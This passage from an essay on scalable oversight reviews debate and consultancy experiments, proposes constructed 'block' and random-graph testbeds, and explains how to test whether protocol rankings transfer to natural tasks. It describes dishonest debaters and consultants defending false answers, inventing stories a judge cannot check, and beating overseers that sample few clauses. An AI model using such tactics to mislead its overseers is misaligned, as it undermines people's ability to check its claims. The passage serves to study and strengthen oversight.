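Finally, most experiments tell a model to defend a false answer, and a model under instructions may lie unconvincingly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong side. Developers had trained these models to be honest, so the results may not hold for a deceptive one. Reinforcement learning can also override the instructions, as it did when Kenton and colleagues prompted a model to be misaligned and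 accuracy rose anyway. In the block testbed, a program can write the false certificate, choosing the one with the fewest broken clauses, so the strength of the lie doesn't depend on a model's willingness to tell it.

Failing a constructed task can be a useful warning even if the task is much simpler than a real one. Suppose half of all proposed methods would work on real reports. Methods that would work pass the block test 95% of the time, and the others pass it 60% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. The warning is valid only if the overseer can check a single block. Otherwise, a failure may mean that the overseer is bad at reading formulas, even though it could follow an argument in words.

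### When the judge cannot see the text

The debate experiments of 2024 used models that are now far out of date, but they are still useful for comparing tasks. Khan and colleagues used the hard questions from *QuALITY*, again hiding the story from the judge and verifying the debaters' quotations. The table gives the judge's accuracy in choosing between two answers.

| Judge | No story, no help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
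|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | probably at least 89% |

The last figure for people comes from readers in the original *QuALITY* study. Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure on their own questions because they kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

The researchers also made debaters and consultants more persuasive by sampling up to 32 versions of an argument and using the one that a model playing the judge rated highest. This raised the real judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Selecting the arguments didn't require knowing the right answer, which is encouraging for training.

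But much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Model judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a consistent story that the judge can't check. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The experiment therefore tested how well debaters retrieve evidence at least as much as how well a judge follows an argument.

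### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth used questions with pictures, which the judge could also see. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro in every task. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

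| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The first judge was probably too weak to make use of a debate, and the last was the same model as the debaters, so the middle two are the fairest test of a weak judge overseeing a stronger model. Their results suggest that debate helps a little or not at all when the judge can see everything. On the picture questions, debate made no significant difference. Every judge did better when it could read the article than when the article was hidden and it was given only a debate about it.

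Other results from the *QuALITY* experiments also weakened on new tasks, so a researcher who had tested debate only on *QuALITY* would have expected too much of it elsewhere. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments did not significantly raise accuracy. More skilled debaters helped the judge slightly on tasks with a hidden article but made little difference on tasks without one.

The 2024 study also shows that judges fail in different ways on constructed and natural questions. The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half came from PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems with premises such as "Fae is a cat", and half came from TruthfulQA, whose questions people wrote to draw out common misconceptions.

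| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reasoned badly | 11 | 1 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The question had more than one reading | 0 | 6 |
| The judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

On the logic problems, the losing debater had often named the flaw correctly, but the judge had not used this information. A judge with perfect logic would have avoided eleven of the twelve errors on the constructed task but only one of the twelve on the natural one. The sample is small and covers a single judge, but it gives a concrete example of the objection about vague words. Improving judges on clean puzzles may do little to help them with loosely worded questions.

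Debate can help even when the judge sees the whole task, as Elasky and colleagues later found on some tasks. Experimenters can use blocks to measure how much hiding information matters by itself. The judge sees all 2,400 clauses in one condition and none in the other, where debaters may quote clauses and a program verifies the quotes, as in the story experiments. The problems, debaters and answer key stay the same. If debate raises the judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the clauses are hidden and by 5 when they are visible, most of the 30 points come from debaters supplying information that the experimenter withheld.

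### People and models as judges

The results depend on the kind of judge as well as the kind of task. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected many of the human judges' mistakes, but the results were mixed when weaker models were the judges. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the topics were probably covered in the models' training data.

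The researchers also tested whether debate could correct a false belief they had put in a judge model's prompt, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. They asked the judge about a more specific claim that depended on that belief. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they heard strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may therefore have been following instructions, which makes it a doubtful substitute for a stubborn person.

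The human result has limits too. People who judged a debate ended up only about nine percentage points more accurate than people who heard a consultant. Their improvement looks larger partly because they happened to start ten points lower. Accuracy on a related claim that the debate had not covered was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

Carro and colleagues name realism as their main limitation. Their questions were hard because people did not know the subject, and answering them did not take a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements without having experts check them. Blocks, by contrast, require no subject knowledge but a lot of careful work. A method that helps people on both kinds of task would be a better candidate for the tram report, which requires both knowledge and care.

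An experimenter who plans to draw conclusions about people needs some human judges. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with both human and model judges, while Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but did not beat consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A sensible compromise is to run every condition with model judges, repeat a few with people, and check whether the differences between conditions are the same for both.

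### Realistic tasks with known answers

Researchers can also look for natural tasks that already have known answers. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends experiments in realistic settings, with both people and models as participants, that simulate the future gap between people and superhuman AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists several methods, including iterated amplification, that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

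AISI wants datasets that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems carry out research. It also wants them to show flat or inverse scaling, meaning that more capable models do no better or do worse. Otherwise, ordinary progress might solve a problem without a new method of oversight.

Blocks are not realistic, but they can show inverse scaling, where the overseer's accuracy falls as the consultant becomes more skilled. A weak consultant who has to defend a false bit may submit random values, which break about 15 of the 120 clauses in a block, while a strong one may find values that break only one. An overseer who reads ten clauses at random catches the weak consultant about 75% of the time and the strong one 8%. An oversight method should remove this decline, which the experimenter can test by varying the consultant's skill.

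AISI also asks for a benchmark on research advice, where there may be no single right answer. A participant in the discussion of prover-estimator debate suggested "proof advice" problems as a stand-in. A typical question is whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters see the textbook's proof, which is hidden from the judge.

The dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof of X, so checking the mathematics won't show whether the textbook uses Y. The judge has to consider which proof the textbook's writer would find natural, given what the book has already covered and what the writer is trying to teach. This is similar to the taste a researcher uses to choose the next experiment. The correct answer is still a plain fact, because the textbook either uses Y or doesn't.

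Collections of computer-checked proofs could supply many such questions. Each proof in mathlib, a large library for the proof checker Lean, refers by name to the theorems it uses. A program could collect these references as true answers and pick false ones from theorems on the same subject that the proof doesn't use. Memorisation would be a serious problem because models have probably read the library, so the questions should come from proofs added after the models' training. The judge also lacks the text, as in the *QuALITY* experiments, so some of debate's benefit might again come from quoting evidence. Prover-estimator debate may also depend on independent lines of evidence, and it is unclear what those would look like here.

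### Replacing the problems with random graphs

A newer four-step approach, synthetic scalable oversight, removes the content of the problems and keeps only the way claims support or contradict one another. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, an index of posts on the subject, dates it to July 2026. It aims to produce problems of any size that keep the statistics of real arguments. Its developers have built it for mathematics, where several agents work together to prove chosen theorems.

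1. **Choose a graph model.** Each theorem is a point in a graph, with a hidden truth value. Links show how much a proof of one statement would help in proving another. Agents try to prove statements, propose new ones or estimate whether they are true, and the graph determines how likely each attempt is to succeed. No agent writes a real proof.
2. **Choose a distribution of graphs.** The developers use a standard random model in which a few theorems have many links and most have few. They then sample the truth values and the strength of the links.
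3. **Train agents on the graphs.** The agents are neural networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total. They learn by reinforcement learning, and dozens of complete training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors.
4. **Search for a better mechanism.** A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' actions and messages into rewards. A second network, with fewer than 500 parameters, represents the rule, and a search program varies its settings and keeps those that lead agents to prove the chosen theorems soonest.

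The search covered about 4,000 mechanisms. The best one beat three that the developers had designed by hand: a shared reward for the whole team, a prediction market, and a payment for proving any statement. The developers cannot yet explain why it works. If the scores are noisy, the best of 4,000 will look better than it is. Even if all the mechanisms were equally good, the highest of 4,000 independent scores would on average be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The experimenter should therefore measure the winner again on graphs not used in the search.

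The second step is the hardest to get right. A debate protocol might do well when arguments form tight clusters and badly when they don't, so the wrong distribution can make the wrong protocol look better. The developers consider tuning the graphs to mathlib, but libraries like it leave out useless theorems and duplicate proofs. In an artificial world without useless theorems, rewarding a proof of any theorem would look sensible. Another option is to ask language models for many statements about a question, both good and bad, and for the links between them.

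For debate, the approach is still a proposal. Nobody has shown that an artificial debate environment ranks protocols in the same order as debates in ordinary language do, and the developers call showing this the most important next milestone. They also have not yet used the trained agents to control real language models and test whether the behaviour carries over to actual mathematics.

### A graph with three claims

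In the simplest debate version, the graph describes how a judge would weigh the claims. Debaters see the whole graph, but the judge sees only the claims they raise. The correct answer is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every claim.

Suppose the question is whether a drug shortens an illness, and there are three claims:

- T: the drug shortens the illness.
- A: patients in a small trial recovered faster.
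- B: patients in a large trial did not recover faster.

The judge is fairly sure that both trials reported these results, and gives more weight to the large one. Four rules express this as numbers:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| A by itself | 9 if true, 1 if false |
| A and T together | 4 if both are true or both false, 1 otherwise |
| B by itself | 9 if true, 1 if false |
| B and T together | 9 if exactly one is true, 1 otherwise |

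The score of a combination of truth values is the product of its weights. If the judge sees only T and A, the combinations in which T is true score 9 × 4 = 36 and 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 37. Those in which T is false score 9 × 1 = 9 and 1 × 4 = 4, for a total of 13. The judge therefore gives T a probability of 37/50, or 74%.

Adding B multiplies the total for a true T by 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 and the total for a false T by 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82. The totals become 666 and 1,066, so the probability that T is true falls to 38%. A judge who sees T and B but not A puts that probability at 18 / (18 + 82) = 18%.

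If the judge has time for only one claim besides T, the verdict depends on who chooses that claim. The debater in favour of the drug will pick A, which makes the judge's probability 36 points too high and the verdict wrong. The opponent will pick B, which makes the probability 20 points too low but the verdict right. If each debater may add one claim and the judge can read both, the judge reaches 38%. A protocol search repeats this comparison over many large graphs to find rules that bring the most important claims to the judge's attention.

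In a graph, the correct answer is the judge's own fully informed opinion. If the large trial were fraudulent and no claim in the graph mentioned the fraud, 38% would still count as correct. Graphs can test whether a protocol brings out the relevant arguments. The answer to a block does not depend on what any judge believes, so blocks can test whether the judge reaches the true answer.

### A transfer test

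Blocks and random graphs both need to be compared directly with natural tasks. Accuracy is unlikely to carry over, since a judge who settles 95% of disputes about clauses will not settle as many about tram lines. The protocols' ranking might carry over, which would be enough to help someone choose between them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols, which is another reason to compare several protocols at once.

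The experimenter runs the same five protocols on blocks and on a natural task with a trustworthy answer key, using the same models and the same measure, such as the agent score difference. Each protocol gets a rank on each task. Invented results might look like this:

| Protocol | Rank on blocks | Rank on the natural task | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One critique | 2 | 3 | 1 |
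| Open consultancy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge alone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Consultancy with assigned answers | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For n protocols, Spearman's rank correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The sum here is 2, so r = 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Of the 120 possible orders of five protocols, one gives a correlation of 1, and the four that swap two neighbours give 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 or more would arise by chance in 5 out of 120 cases, or about 4% of the time.

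That figure assumes that every order was equally likely beforehand. If everyone already expects consultancy with assigned answers to come last, only the order of the other four is informative. They have 24 possible orders, four of which give 0.9 or more, so the probability of reaching that level by chance rises to 17%. The experimenter should choose protocols whose order is uncertain and publish the order found on blocks before running the natural task.

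The ranks also have to be stable. Protocols that differ by only a point or two in accuracy can swap ranks by chance. One check is to split the block tasks into two halves and rank the protocols on each. If the two rankings disagree, a poor match with the natural task can't show whether the block tasks are realistic. The judge should start at a similar accuracy on the block and natural tasks, so that the protocols have similar room to improve.

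With people as judges, 384 judgements per protocol at ten minutes each take 320 hours for one task and 640 for two. This is expensive but possible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, which took more than a thousand hours.

The experimenter needs more than one natural task, because different tasks may give different rankings of the protocols. The experimenter could use programs with hidden tests, long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, and proof advice. If the rankings on these three tasks correlate at only 0.5 with each other, we should not expect blocks to predict any of them much better. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other but at 0.2 with the ranking on blocks, blocks are a poor guide for choosing a protocol.

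If the orders differ, the experimenter can look for the cause by changing the blocks one step at a time. The first step rewrites the clauses as a word puzzle, the second removes the division into blocks, and the third adds clues with two readings. Suppose debate ranks first until the third step, then falls below a single critique. The experimenter would know that ambiguous wording can reverse the choice of protocol, and could try a rule that requires debaters to agree on definitions before they argue.
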